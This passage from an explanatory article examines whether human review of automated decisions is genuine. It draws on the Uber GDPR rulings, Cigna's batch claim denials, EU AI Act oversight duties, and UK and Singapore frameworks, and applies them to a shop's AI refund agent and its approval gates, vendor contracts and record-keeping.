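In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, says Uber hadn't shown that the work of its team in Kraków was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber had described a procedure but couldn't show how a person had influenced these decisions, or that anyone had contacted the three drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that real human intervention was plausible in the fourth case because the driver had been to an interview before Uber closed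 the account. The interview therefore carried more weight than agreement between two employees.

The fourth driver gained little from it. Metikoš explains that the court limited the right to an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR to decisions made solely by automated means. The other three drivers were entitled to learn which factors Uber had considered and roughly how much each had counted, but the court didn't find that Uber had wrongly refused the fourth driver's request. Metikoš prefers the broader reading that Austria's data protection authority adopted in 2020, because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a person finally makes. On the Amsterdam court's reading, a company that adds a genuine reviewer may owe the affected person less explanation.

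In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for decisions in which it found no reviewer. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, says that Uber had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud and low ratings. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the case covers 2018 to 2022 and that Uber will appeal. Uber says it has never automated permanent deactivations and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

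A refused $400 refund may not affect a customer seriously enough for Article 22 to apply. Closing the account of a trader whose income depends on sales through the shop's website would be much closer to the Uber cases. The approval gate described so far wouldn't help that trader, because it holds only payments the agent proposes. Nobody reviews the agent's decision to refuse a refund or close an account, so the shop needs a second gate for those decisions.

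California's privacy regulations define human involvement more exactly. The reviewer must know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision, must analyse that output along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision. If a business meets this test, its technology is exempt from the regulations on automated decisions. Those regulations cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare, and businesses already using such technology must comply by January 2027. As in Amsterdam, a company has a reason to claim that its reviewer is genuine, so the evidence for that claim is important.

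### 1.2 seconds at Cigna

In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna signed off claim denials in batches. Software first compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for it, and flagged mismatches. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

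At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. Two minutes on each would have taken 10,000 hours. Every denial carried the name of a qualified doctor with the authority to reject it, so someone checking only the signatures would have found nothing wrong.

Cigna disputed the reporting. It said that the system sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that the review took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. Patients could still end up with the bill. At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, doctors could not have read most of the files, though they may have examined a few properly and signed the rest without looking.

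Cigna's software applied a fixed list and wasn't an AI agent, but the same thing could happen at an approval gate. If the shop added a button that approved 50 refunds at once, the log would list 50 decisions under the supervisor's name, even though her only decision would have been to press the button.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main human oversight duties apply to high-risk systems. Article 14, which is mostly about design, requires the company that provides the system to make it possible for people to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. Article 26 requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That company must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if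 it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

The two articles divide responsibility sensibly. If a supplier sells a screen with no way to reject an action, it can't blame the supervisor for approving one. A shop can't blame the supplier if it gives the supervisor a good screen but only ten seconds per refund. Like the GDPR guidance and California's regulations, the Act sets no minimum time for a review, although "support" could reasonably include enough time to do one.

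These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them in July 2026. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

Most of the work described here will probably fall outside them even then, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include retail refunds, ordinary customer emails, sending transcripts to a supplier or paying for coffee machine tanks. An agent that assessed people's creditworthiness, priced their health insurance or decided whether they qualified for public benefits would probably count as high-risk.

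The list of high-risk systems includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. If the shop used an AI system to score the supervisor's attention and decide whether she kept her job, that system could be high-risk even though the refund agent was not.

### Singapore and the UK

Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI, from IMDA, covers both refund agents and hiring agents. It advises companies to divide responsibility among the leaders who set an agent's goals and limits, the teams that build it, the security staff and the people who use it. It also advises them to agree on responsibilities with outside suppliers and to check whether human oversight is working. A shop could use it to fill in the table for its failed refund. But the framework is voluntary, so a customer who lost $400 couldn't sue the shop just for ignoring it.

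British financial regulators can act against individuals. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most regulated financial firms, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulator has to prove the failure, so a manager isn't liable merely because something went wrong.

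The regime isn't specific to AI, but one case shows how it could apply to an agent from an outside supplier. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system run by Sabis, a company in the same banking group, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. The regulator found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised the outsourcing, including getting enough assurance that Sabis was ready.

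This is close to the opposite of a moral crumple zone, because the person responsible has the power to delay the project. But a manager who faces a personal fine may add approvals mainly to show that she took reasonable steps. Those approvals add paperwork and tire the supervisor, and unless someone measures what they catch, the firm won't know whether they help.

### When several companies are involved

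The shop may rent its refund agent from a customer-service software company, which builds it on another company's language model. A third company may move the money. Each controls something the others can't see. The shop sets the refund limit, the agent's permissions and the supervisor's workload. The software company designs the approval screen, and the model developer decides when to replace the model.

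Suppliers' standard terms commonly make the customer responsible for checking a model's output, disclaim any promise of accuracy, and cap the damages the supplier will pay. Suppose the shop pays $12,000 a year for its agent and the contract caps damages at one year's fees. If a software defect sends $90,000 to the wrong customers and the shop can't recover it, the shop loses at least $78,000. Before signing, the shop should compare the cap with the most the agent could send before anyone noticed a mistake, and reduce that amount if the gap is too big.

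Jerry Caviston, who runs the software company Archive360, tells ITPro that a provider may share responsibility for a defect, but that a business can't give an agent access to its systems and then blame the vendor. This position suits vendors. It is right about access, which only the shop can grant, but less convincing when the defect comes from an update the shop had no chance to test. Green describes a double standard in which governments and vendors praise an algorithm's abilities, then blame the human operator when it fails. A vendor shouldn't be able to sell an agent as more accurate than the shop's staff and then rely on those staff to catch all its errors.

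A company that supplies a score can be legally responsible for an automated decision even if its contract leaves the final choice to the client. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender draws strongly on it. A company that sells fraud scores to shops could be in the same position if the shops nearly always follow them and the consequences for shoppers are serious enough.

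*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, sorts these arrangements by how much common governance the agents share. If the shop governs every agent, it can change or stop any of them. On a marketplace with agreed rules, it can stop its own agent but needs the marketplace to act against someone else's. On the open internet, where a customer's agent might negotiate a refund with the shop's agent, there may be nobody with authority over both. The shop can then rely only on its own controls, such as a refund limit that outside messages cannot change.

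Working out what happened takes records from several of these companies. For the thief's refund, the shop needs

- the agent's exact instruction and the screen as the supervisor saw it
- the date on which the card changed and the account that changed it
- the versions of the model, the agent's instructions and the refund rules in use that day
- the times of the request and the decision, and the number of requests waiting
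- the payment company's confirmation of where the money went.

The supplier may hold the record of the model version, and the payment company may hold the record of the confirmation, so the shop's contracts should give it access to both and require notice of updates and incidents. A shared reference number lets the shop match one company's records with another's. The shop should keep the records for as long as customers can dispute a payment, which may be longer than a supplier keeps them by default.

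The saved screen is the easiest of these to overlook. As Mondaq notes, an approval record may show that someone approved an action without showing what information that person had. The supervisor's name is the only one in the log, but if the software company redesigns the screen in June and the customer complains in July, the shop may be unable to tell whether she ignored a warning or never saw one.
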